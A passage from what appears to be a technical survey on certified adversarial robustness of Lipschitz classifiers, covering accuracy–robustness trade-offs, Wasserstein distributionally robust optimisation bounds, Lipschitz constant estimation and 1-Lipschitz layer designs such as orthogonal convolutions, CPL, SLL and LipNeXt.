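Bhagoji's group shows how a trade-off can arise when the classes overlap. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The first coordinate of μ is 2, and 100 others are 0.3. These 100 weak coordinates are very informative together, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with r = 0.5 can cancel the difference between the classes in all of them at once. Their theorem implies that the best classifier under attack uses only the first coordinate.

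| Classifier | Ordinary error | Adversarial error at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack (all coordinates) | 0.016% | 80% |
| Best under attack (first coordinate only) | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The trade-off also depends on the norm. For an $\ell_2$ attacker and the same data, one classifier is best at every radius.

These results are compatible because they assume different distributions. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so they are not r-separated for any positive r.

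A trade-off can also arise without overlap if the attack is large enough. In the machine readings at r = 2, the attacker can change 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, so a classifier that labels all four readings correctly has an adversarial error of at least 50%. Moving the boundary to 3.5 misclassifies the reading of 3 but protects the other three, so the error is 25% both with and without the attack.

Whether this example shows a real conflict depends on the definition of adversarial error. The standard definition keeps the original label, so if the attacker raises a sound reading of 1 to 3, the classifier should still call it sound, even though a reading of 3 is faulty. Pydi and Jog describe an alternative that uses the true label of the perturbed input. Under that definition, a classifier that matches the true labelling everywhere has no adversarial error at any radius, so the trade-off disappears.

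For images, the dispute is therefore about whether the underlying classes are separated at the radii of interest, which can't be established from separation in a sample. Even if the classes are separated, finding the robust classifier may be difficult. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise to new data. Dai and colleagues found a large gap even on the training data. With three CIFAR-10 classes and 1,000 images per class, adversarial training could not get the training error much below 0.6 at a radius where the limit was close to zero. They suggest that the network may not be flexible enough or that the optimisation may have failed, but larger networks reduced the gap only slightly, and only at small radii.

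## How much can the loss rise when the data distribution moves?

The exact limit in the previous section applies to an attacker who moves each input by at most r. Data can also change without an attacker, for example when a sensor drifts or a different camera takes the photographs. Such a change may leave most inputs almost unchanged and move a few a long way. If the loss is a Lipschitz function of the input, the average distance moved still limits the rise in expected loss.

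### A bound from the average distance moved

Let D be the distribution of labelled inputs, with both classes together, and let D′ be the distribution after the change. Assume for now that labels stay fixed, so that $W_1(D, D')$ is the least average distance that inputs must move within their own class. Let h(x, y) be the loss, and suppose that for each label its Lipschitz constant in x is at most K. Then

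$$\mathbb{E}_{D'} h - \mathbb{E}_{D} h \le K\, W_1(D, D').$$

The bound holds because h/K is 1-Lipschitz, so its means under D and D′ differ by at most $W_1$. For the hinge loss, K can be the Lipschitz constant of the score, because the loss never changes faster than the score.

The score f(x) = x − 2, with K = 1, gives zero hinge loss on all four machine readings. If the instrument drifts and every reading rises by 0.4, only the sound machine that used to read 1 has a positive loss, 0.4, so the hinge risk rises from 0 to 0.1. Here $W_1$ is 0.4, so the bound allows a rise of 0.4. If only that machine's reading rises by 0.4, $W_1$ is 0.1 and the rise in risk equals the bound.

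### Training for the worst distribution nearby

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in some set around the training data. If the set is a $W_1$ ball of radius s, the inequality above gives

$$\sup_{W_1(D, D') \le s} \mathbb{E}_{D'} h \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D h + sK.$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, which is much easier to compute than a search over all nearby distributions. Whether the two sides are equal depends on the shape of the loss. A second formula for the left-hand side makes this visible:

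$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda s + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\, \sup_{x'} \big[ h(x', y) - \lambda\, d(x, x') \big] \right\}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves this kind of duality in a very general setting. We can think of λ as a penalty per unit of distance. The supremum is then the largest value of the loss minus the penalty that an adversary can reach by moving the input x. When λ = K, moving x never raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the formula reduces to the upper bound. The bound is loose only if some smaller λ gives a smaller total.

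If the loss is convex in x and inputs can lie anywhere in the space, no penalty below K per unit of distance moved gives a finite bound. Far enough along its steepest direction, the loss rises at a rate arbitrarily close to K, so with a smaller penalty the adversary can increase the loss minus the penalty without limit. The worst-case expected loss therefore equals $\mathbb{E}_D h + sK$.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, obtain this equality for linear classifiers with score ⟨w, x⟩ and a loss such as the hinge or logistic loss. The penalty is then s times the dual norm of w, which is the Lipschitz constant of the score. Statisticians had long added such norms to the loss to prevent overfitting, and the equality shows that the weight on the norm can be interpreted as the radius of the ball.

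For non-linear scores, the hinge loss is usually not convex in x, so the penalised objective is only an upper bound. The soft-margin Lipschitz classifier of von Luxburg and Bousquet minimises this bound. Dividing its objective by CN, where N is the number of examples, gives the average hinge loss plus Lip(f)/(CN), so the radius is s = 1/(CN).

With positives at 0 and 10 and negatives at 1 and 20, the best score was constant for C below 1/11. This corresponds to a radius above 2.75, which is half the $W_1$ distance between the classes. Each class makes up half of the data, so an adversary can move one class onto the other within this radius, and then no score does better than a constant.

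### What the worst distribution looks like

The near-worst distributions in this theory can be strange. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh's group constructs them by moving a tiny share of a single training example's probability mass extremely far.

Suppose the score for the machine readings is 2(x − 2). All four hinge losses are zero, K is 2, and with s = 0.1 the worst-case risk is 0.2. An adversary can approach this risk by moving a share γ of the total mass from the sound reading of 1 up by 0.1/γ. The loss on that share becomes 0.2/γ − 1, so the risk is 0.2 − γ. With γ = 0.001, one machine in a thousand now reads 101, and the risk is 0.199. A smaller γ brings the risk closer to 0.2, but no distribution reaches it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives a similar example, in which distributions on two points approach the worst case but none attains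 it.

A reading of 101 may be physically impossible, so *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) guarantees equality for convex losses only when inputs can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Pixel values have a limited range, so the penalty can overstate the risk for images even when the loss is convex.

### How loose the bound is for other losses

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, bound the gap for losses that are not convex. Let $\bar h$ be the convex envelope of h, which is the largest closed convex function that never exceeds it, and let $\bar K$ be its Lipschitz constant. The penalised loss exceeds the true worst case by at most

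$$sK - \max\left\{0,\; s\bar K - \mathbb{E}_D(h - \bar h)\right\}.$$

For a convex loss, the envelope is the loss itself and the gap is zero. For a bounded loss on the whole space, the envelope is constant, so $\bar K$ is zero and the formula allows a gap as large as the entire penalty. The gap is that large when all the data lie where the loss is already at its maximum, because no movement can raise it.

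The table shows the gap for the score x − 2 and a hinge loss capped at 1. The loss starts at zero on all four readings. The second column gives the risk when an adversary can move each reading by at most s, and the third gives the worst-case risk over the $W_1$ ball.

| Budget s | Each reading moves by at most s | $W_1$ ball of radius s | Upper bound sK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
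| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |

Up to s = 0.5, the adversary can use the whole budget on the readings of 1 and 3, where each unit of distance adds one unit of loss. After that, both losses are at the cap. The next best target is the reading of 0, which must move by 2 to raise its loss by 1, so each unit of distance adds only half a unit of loss.

For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove only an upper bound. With fixed labels, the penalty in this bound is s times the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the product of the layers' constants. As Tsuzuku's experiment suggested, that product can greatly exceed the network's true constant, which loosens the bound further. A network that is 1-Lipschitz by design avoids this extra looseness, and its hinge risk rises by at most s.

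### Balls in other metrics

Husain, in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, replaces $W_1$ with any integral probability metric. Let $\Theta(h)$ be the smallest factor by which we must stretch the closed convex hull of the metric's function class until it contains h. For $W_1$ this is the Lipschitz constant, and for the other metrics it is the norm that defines their function class, such as the largest absolute value for total variation. On a compact space, the worst expected loss in a ball of radius ε exceeds the ordinary one by exactly

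$$\inf_{h_1 + h_2 = h} \left\{ \sup h_1 - \mathbb{E}_D h_1 + \varepsilon\, \Theta(h_2) \right\}.$$

This is an upper bound because, for any split of the loss into two parts, moving the distribution cannot push the mean of the first part above its maximum and raises the mean of the second by at most $\varepsilon\,\Theta(h_2)$. Husain's theorem shows that the bound is exact for the best split.

Splitting the loss into parts helps when it is steep only because of small oscillations. Husain's example is h(t) = sin 2t + t, with t normally distributed around zero and a $W_1$ radius of 1. The steepest slope of h is 3, so the Lipschitz penalty is also 3. But sin 2t has a mean of 0 and a maximum of 1, so its expected value can rise by at most 1. The other part, t, has a slope of 1, so its expected value can also rise by at most 1. The expected value of h can therefore rise by at most 2.

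Husain also shows that the simple penalty $\varepsilon\,\Theta(h)$ is exact if and only if h minimises a regularised objective for distinguishing D from some other distribution μ. Equivalently, for a non-constant h, μ lies at distance ε from D and h/Θ(h) attains the supremum that defines this distance, so the loss is a multiple of a function that best distinguishes the two distributions. The worst-case distribution is then μ.

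The choice of metric determines which changes the guarantee covers. In total variation, scaled to have a maximum of 2, corrupting 5% of the inputs moves the distribution by at most 0.1. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, subtracting ½ makes its absolute value at most ½, so the expected loss rises by at most 0.05, no matter how far the corrupted inputs move. But a slight drift in every input can move the distribution by the full 2. The total variation bound is then useless, while $W_1$ handles this kind of change well.

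### Attacks as movements of the distribution

If an attacker moves every input by at most $r$, pairing each input with its attacked version gives a coupling whose average distance is at most $r$. The attacked distribution is therefore within $W_1$ distance $r$ of $D$, so the expected loss under attack is at most $\mathbb{E}_D h + rK$.

The ball also contains stronger attacks. Cranko and colleagues show that the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the worst an attacker can cause by moving inputs an average distance of at most r, with some allowed to move further than others. The two are equal if no single input has positive probability and the loss is continuous on a compact set that contains all the data. The first condition matters because a transport plan can split the mass at one input between several places, whereas an attacker has to move all of it to the same place.

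With the score 2(x − 2) and an average budget of 0.1 over four readings, an attacker can move one reading by at most 0.4, but a reading has to move by more than 0.5 before its hinge loss becomes positive. The attacker therefore cannot raise the loss, while the worst case over the ball is 0.2. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers this gap disappears if some training example already lies where the loss is steepest, which for the hinge loss means a score margin below 1.

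The distributional guarantee can therefore be much weaker against ordinary attacks than certificates for individual inputs. With the score x − 2 and r = 0.5, the hinge risk under attack is at most 0.5. The adversarial error is then at most 50%, since the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss. The certified radii show that the error is zero, because every reading is at least 1 from the boundary. However, those radii give no protection if 1% of the readings move by 50, while the $W_1$ bound of 0.5 still applies because the average movement is still 0.5.

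Cranko and colleagues tested how tight the bounds are in practice on 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers with random coefficients, using MNIST images. They estimated the loss under attack with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the loss, and compared it with the Lipschitz-penalised loss. The two were close for all the classifiers. The coefficients were not trained, so the result may not carry over to trained classifiers, whose losses on most inputs are small and flat.

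### Choosing the radius from data

A $W_1$ ball can also protect against sampling error. If the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the expected loss on new data. In high dimensions the ball must be very large, because the distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks slowly as the sample size $N$ grows. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore derive a second guarantee, for models of bounded size, in which the radius shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. They cite a result by Blanchet and colleagues that radii of this order are asymptotically optimal, although the ball is then too small to contain the true distribution reliably.

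Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, avoid the problem by building the metric from the losses themselves. Their set contains every distribution whose second moment is within a set limit and under which no candidate model's expected loss exceeds its sample average by more than ε. The choice of ε depends only on how quickly averages of the loss converge, so ε can shrink as $N^{-1/2}$, apart from logarithmic factors, in any dimension. The method also covers data that are heavy-tailed, contain outliers or come from Markov chains. It performed well in experiments on inventory management and on regression with corrupted data.

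This solves a different problem from adversarial robustness. The radius ε is an amount of loss, not a distance between inputs, so it does not measure how large a perturbation the model can withstand.

### When labels can change too

So far, an adversary could move inputs but not change labels. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh et al. point out that ordinary norm penalties rest on the same assumption, which they call untenable in most applications. Their more general distance adds κ for switching a label, so the adversary can use part of its budget to change labels.

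For the score x − 2, the faulty reading of 6 has a score of 4, so relabelling it as sound raises its hinge loss from 0 to 5. If κ = 2, a budget of 0.1 allows 5% of the total mass to be relabelled, which raises the risk to 0.25. Moving inputs with the same budget raises the risk by only 0.1. Relabelling increases the loss most where the prediction is most confident, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not limit this increase.

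### Moving to a new domain without labels

In domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labelled data in one setting, the source, and has to work in another, the target, where we have inputs but no labels. We can then estimate $W_1$ only between the two distributions of inputs, S and T. Shen and colleagues proved a bound for this case. Let $e_S(f)$ and $e_T(f)$ be the average absolute difference between the score and the label in each domain. If scores lie between −1 and 1, this is the same as the hinge risk. For any score f with Lipschitz constant at most K,

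$$e_T(f) \le e_S(f) + 2K\, W_1(S, T) + \lambda^*, \qquad \lambda^* = \min_{g}\,\big[e_S(g) + e_T(g)\big],$$

where g ranges over the same K-Lipschitz scores. The term λ* is the joint error, the lowest total error that a single score can have in the two domains.

1. **Compare f with the best joint score.** Let g be the score that attains the minimum. By the triangle inequality, $e_T(f)$ is at most $e_T(g)$ plus the average of |f − g| over the target.
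2. **Return to the source.** The function |f − g| is 2K-Lipschitz, so its average over the target exceeds its average over the source by at most $2K\,W_1(S, T)$.
3. **Use the source labels.** The average of |f − g| over the source is at most $e_S(f) + e_S(g)$. Adding the terms gives the bound.

Suppose every machine reading rises by 0.1 while the machines stay the same. The score x − 2, clipped between −1 and 1, has a source error of 0 and a target error of 0.025. The distance between the input distributions is 0.1, and the joint error with K = 1 is 0.025, so the bound is 0.225. If we knew the target labels, the inequality for fixed labels would give a bound of 0.1.

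Suppose the readings keep the same distribution but a new instrument reverses their meaning, so that 0 and 1 indicate faults and 3 and 6 indicate sound machines. $W_1(S, T)$ is zero, yet the classifier is wrong on every target input, with an error of 2. No score can fit both labellings, and the joint error is also 2. The bound is correct but useless, because 2 is the largest error a score between −1 and 1 can have. We cannot measure the joint error without target labels, so a small distance between the input distributions is no evidence that the classifier will work.

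*Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (Vayer and Gribonval, 2021) studies whether MMD could replace $W_1$ in bounds for Lipschitz classifiers. MMD is easier to estimate in high dimensions, but replacing $W_1$ with it would require an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance in terms of a power of MMD. Vayer and Gribonval show that no such bound holds for all distributions, and derive conditions on the distributions and the kernel under which one does.

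## How are neural networks built to be 1-Lipschitz?

All the guarantees so far need an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. For an ordinarily trained network, bounds that are quick to compute are very loose, and accurate ones take too much computation for large networks. Most researchers in this field therefore build networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs.

### Measuring the constant after training

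A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a bias, with activation functions such as ReLU. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector and equals the largest singular value of W. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The Lipschitz constant of a composition of functions is at most the product of their constants, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L.

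Two small matrices show how loose this bound can be:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1/2)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1/2, 2)$ both have a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$ is 4. But $W_2$ undoes the scaling by $W_1$, so the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we stack ten such pairs, the constant is still 1, but the bound exceeds a million.

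Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the product is exact only when, at every activation layer, the direction one matrix stretches most lines up with the direction the next matrix stretches most. They calculate that if these directions are random, the layers are wide and each matrix has one dominant direction, each activation layer makes the bound too large by a factor of π, or about 100 in total for five linear layers. Real weight matrices rarely have a single dominant direction, so they treat this as the most a better method could gain. They also prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers and ReLU between them.

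### Tighter bounds and their cost

The method LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives much tighter bounds. It uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Consider a network $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b)$. Let u be a change in the input, $v = W_1 u$ the resulting change before the ReLU, and z the change after it. Each $z_i$ lies between 0 and $v_i$, so $z_i(v_i - z_i) \ge 0$. LipSDP looks for non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ and the smallest ρ such that, for all u and z,

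$$\|W_2 z\|^2 - \rho\,\|u\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i z_i (v_i - z_i) \le 0.$$

The sum is never negative for changes that the network can produce, so $\|W_2 z\|^2 \le \rho\|u\|^2$ and L is at most √ρ. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that constrains the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. For the two matrices above, with weights ¼ and 4 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side becomes $-(u_1 - z_1/2)^2 - (u_2 - 2z_2)^2$, which is never positive, so LipSDP finds the exact constant of 1.

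Fazlyab and colleagues also propose a more accurate version that couples pairs of hidden units, but the inequality behind it is false. If the inputs to two ReLU units both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, the inequality requires the two outputs to change equally, yet only the first changes. Only the versions without this coupling, which use at most one weight per hidden unit, give a guarantee.

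*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes severe problems in scaling these methods to the deep and wide networks that people use in practice. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split the large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the computation without loosening the bound. Even so, such methods remain far less scalable than multiplying spectral norms.

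Even an exact value of L would not move a decision boundary away from the data. The boundary of the ResNet-56 described earlier was so close to the image that no valid certificate could have been large. If L stays fixed during training, a larger margin always means a larger certified radius, so training can optimize that radius directly.

### How norm limits waste slope

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. In the example, the matrices become diag(1, ¼) and diag(¼, 1), and the network computes ReLU(x)/4. The product bound was four times too large, so dividing by it leaves a true constant of ¼. The certificate still uses 1, so it gives a radius four times smaller than it could.

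Limiting each layer's norm to 1 can also reduce the slope of a ReLU network. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The hidden layer has weights (1, −1) and the output layer has weights (1, 1), so both have norm √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer, $\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i x + b_i)$, cannot compute $|x|$ if its weight vectors v and w have length at most 1. For large positive x, only units with $w_i > 0$ contribute to the slope, which is the sum of $v_i w_i$ over those units. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can reach 1 only if w has no negative entries. But then no unit contributes to the slope when x is large and negative, so the slope there is 0 instead of −1. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues showed that stacking more norm-constrained ReLU layers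 does not remove this limitation.

### Gradient norm preservation

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the score one layer at a time, from the output to the input. A layer with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot lengthen the gradient, so for the gradient to have length 1 at the input, as a signed distance function requires, no layer may shorten it. This property is called gradient norm preservation, and both kinds of layer must have it.

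An orthogonal weight matrix makes a linear layer 1-Lipschitz. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, which means that all its singular values are 1 and it preserves every vector's length. Since it stretches no direction more than another, successive layers have no most-stretched directions that need to align, and a product of orthogonal matrices also preserves length.

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation that divides the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length, whereas ReLU sets the gradient to zero at every inactive unit. GroupSort with groups of two is called MaxMin and returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair.

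We can check by hand that MaxMin recovers the absolute value:

1. The hidden layer has weights (1, −1)/√2, a vector of length 1. It turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sorting the pair in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The output layer also has weights (1, −1)/√2. It returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both layers have norm 1, and the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

### What such networks can approximate

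The corresponding general result is a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem for Lipschitz functions. Let $\mathcal A$ be a family of L-Lipschitz functions on a compact metric space. Suppose that $\mathcal A$ contains the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members, and that for any two distinct points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ L d(x, y), some member equals a at x and b at y. Then members of $\mathcal A$ can approximate every L-Lipschitz function on the space with arbitrarily small maximum error.

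GroupSort networks meet the condition on maxima because two networks can run side by side and a final sort can pick the larger output. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, two 1-Lipschitz networks side by side still form a 1-Lipschitz function, but in the $\ell_2$ norm, Luo and colleagues' general bound for joined outputs allows a constant of √2. Anil and colleagues' theorem accordingly concerns weights constrained in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over immediately to the $\ell_2$ norm, which most certificates use. The theorem also covers only functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for score vectors, which classifiers with several classes need.

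ReLU can still work in residual networks, where each layer adds its input to the result of its computation. Murari and colleagues (2025) proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a compact set. For example, with a single input, the residual layer x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −x for positive x and x for negative x, so it computes −|x| exactly. Because the input bypasses the ReLU, the layer still has a slope of 1 where the ReLU outputs zero.

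### Penalties and spectral normalisation

Parseval networks, an early design by Cisse and colleagues, keep ordinary weight matrices but add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W has $W^\top W = I$. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces W by $W\left(I + \tfrac12(I - W^\top W)\right)$, which Brau and colleagues identify as the Björck–Bowie algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

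During training, however, the classification loss moves the weight matrices away from orthogonality, and there is time for only a few correction steps after each update. The matrices are therefore only close to orthogonal, and there is no strict bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by replacing W with $W/\|W\|_2$. It finds the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W^\top W$ and rescales it until it points in the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that automatic differentiation software can do this multiplication without writing out the matrix, which is very large for a convolution. The procedure takes little computation, although stopping it early leaves the constant slightly above 1. Its main drawback, as in the diag(1, ¼) example, is that only the largest singular value becomes 1, and the others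 may be much smaller.

### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

Another approach lets gradient descent change a matrix θ freely and computes the layer's weights from θ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Several of these formulas start from $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric ($A^\top = -A$).

- **Cayley transform:** $Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$. Transposing I + A gives I − A, and the two matrices commute, so all the factors in $Q^\top Q$ cancel. The cost is a matrix inversion. Luo and colleagues note that the formula cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue.
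- **Matrix exponential:** $Q = I + A + A^2/2! + A^3/3! + \dots$ The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) apply this series to convolutions and cut it off after a few terms, so the result is only approximately orthogonal.
- **Polar factor:** $Q = \theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$, which rescales all singular values of an invertible θ to 1. The LOT layer finds the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method.
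- **Block reflector (BRO):** $Q = I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$. The matrix after the 2 projects a vector onto the span of θ's columns, so Q reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. Reversing a part of a vector doesn't change its length. The formula is exact without a series, but θ must have fewer columns than rows. If θ is square and invertible, Q is always −I.

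As a check on the Cayley transform, let θ have the entry ½ in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \cdot \frac{4}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of Q have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so Q is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

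Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position. A convolution multiplies its input by a matrix, but for an image of 32 by 32 pixels with 64 channels (values per pixel), that matrix has 65,536 rows. If the kernel wraps around the edges of the image, a Fourier transform splits the matrix into one 64 by 64 block per frequency. The Fourier transform preserves length when suitably scaled, so the convolution is orthogonal if every block is. Cayley, LOT and BRO layers orthogonalise each block separately. The kernel of the orthogonalised convolution is usually as large as the image, so these layers have to apply the Fourier transform to every input, even after training.

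The BCOP layer of Li and colleagues builds an orthogonal convolution without Fourier transforms. For a k by k kernel, it multiplies together 2k − 1 simple orthogonal pieces.

### Rescaling and residual layers

Almost Orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layers only require a spectral norm of at most 1. They multiply a free matrix P by a diagonal matrix D with entries

$$D_{ii} = \Big(\sum_j \big|P^\top P\big|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

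PD never stretches a vector x. The squared length $\|PDx\|^2$ is the sum over i and j of $(P^\top P)_{ij} D_{ii} x_i D_{jj} x_j$, and each product $|D_{ii}x_i D_{jj}x_j|$ is at most half of $D_{ii}^2x_i^2 + D_{jj}^2x_j^2$. Because $P^\top P$ is symmetric, the whole sum is at most $\sum_i D_{ii}^2 x_i^2 \sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}$. By the definition of D, this equals $\sum_i x_i^2$, the squared length of x.

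For example, if P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then $P^\top P$ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), with sums 2 and 3. Dividing P's columns by √2 and √3 gives a matrix with singular values 1 and about 0.41, so the layer has the maximum allowed slope in one direction but a smaller slope in the other. If P's columns are perpendicular, AOL scales each one to length 1, and the slope is 1 in every direction.

Residual connections need a different construction. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, x + φ(x) can have a constant of 2, and 32 such layers can have a constant of more than four billion. The Convex Potential Layer (CPL) subtracts a carefully chosen term instead:

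$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The layer's matrix of derivatives is $I - 2W^\top S W/\|W\|_2^2$, where S is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that marks the active units. The eigenvalues of $W^\top S W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so the eigenvalues of the full matrix lie between −1 and 1. Because the full matrix is also symmetric, it never lengthens a vector, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|.

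CPL needs the power method to find the spectral norm, but SDP-based Lipschitz Layers (SLL) use AOL's row sums instead. In the simplest case, the layer is $x - 2W^\top T^{-1}\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where T is the diagonal matrix of row sums of $|WW^\top|$. By the AOL argument, $T^{-1/2}W$ has norm at most 1, and the rest of the proof is the same as for CPL.

### Comparing the costs

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues worked out how the computational requirements of seven designs grow. In the table, s is the image width in pixels, c is the number of channels, k is the kernel width in pixels, and t is the number of iterations or terms. The middle column gives the leading order of the extra work on the weights at each training step. This work is unnecessary after training because the weights no longer change.

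| Layer | Extra work on the weights | Work on each input |
|---|---|---|
| AOL | $c^3k^4$ | One convolution |
| BCOP | $c^3kt + c^3k^3$ | One convolution |
| Cayley | $s^2c^3$ | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | $s^2c^3t$ | Fourier transforms |
| SOC | $c^2k^2t$ | 5 convolutions in training, 12 afterwards |
| CPL | $s^2c^2k^2$ | Two convolutions |
| SLL | $c^3k^4$ | Two convolutions |

In their timings, training with CPL was only slightly slower than with standard convolutions, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower, and the largest LOT model did not fit in 80 gigabytes of GPU memory.

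Within a fixed training time, the layers that contain a skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally had the highest certified accuracy. AOL, CPL and SLL showed no sign of vanishing gradients in the comparison, although none of them guarantees gradient norm preservation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which these three layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training, which may explain the result. If so, training recovers much of the slope that the formulas allow the layers to lose.

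### Updating orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt is a 1-Lipschitz design with up to two billion parameters. It does not compute orthogonal weights from free ones. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and every training step multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix. Let X be a weight matrix, G the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η the learning rate. The basic update is

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(A), \qquad A = -\frac{\eta}{4}\left(X^\top G - G^\top X\right).$$

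A is skew-symmetric, so exp(A) is orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal. In two dimensions, each update rotates X by a small angle. A represents a single step and is usually tiny, so a few terms of the series are enough to approximate exp(A). SOC uses the same exponential, but its exponent represents the whole weight matrix and can be large.

Hu and colleagues approximate the exponential of A by I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, add one or two more terms for norms up to 1, and compute the full exponential only for larger norms. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. In two dimensions, the three-term approximation stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million per step, but the error could reach 0.2% over 10,000 steps. They therefore use the singular value decomposition of X to replace it with the nearest orthogonal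 matrix after each epoch, or pass through the training data.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that stabilises training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal. For instance, averaging the identity with a 90-degree rotation gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt therefore adds up the recent exponents A, returns to the earlier weights and applies half the total. In this example, the result is a 45-degree rotation.

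The design combines these updates with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient. The published pseudo-code omits the step that makes the rescaled matrix skew-symmetric. Implementations need that step because otherwise exp(A) is not orthogonal.

### Spatial shifts in place of convolutions

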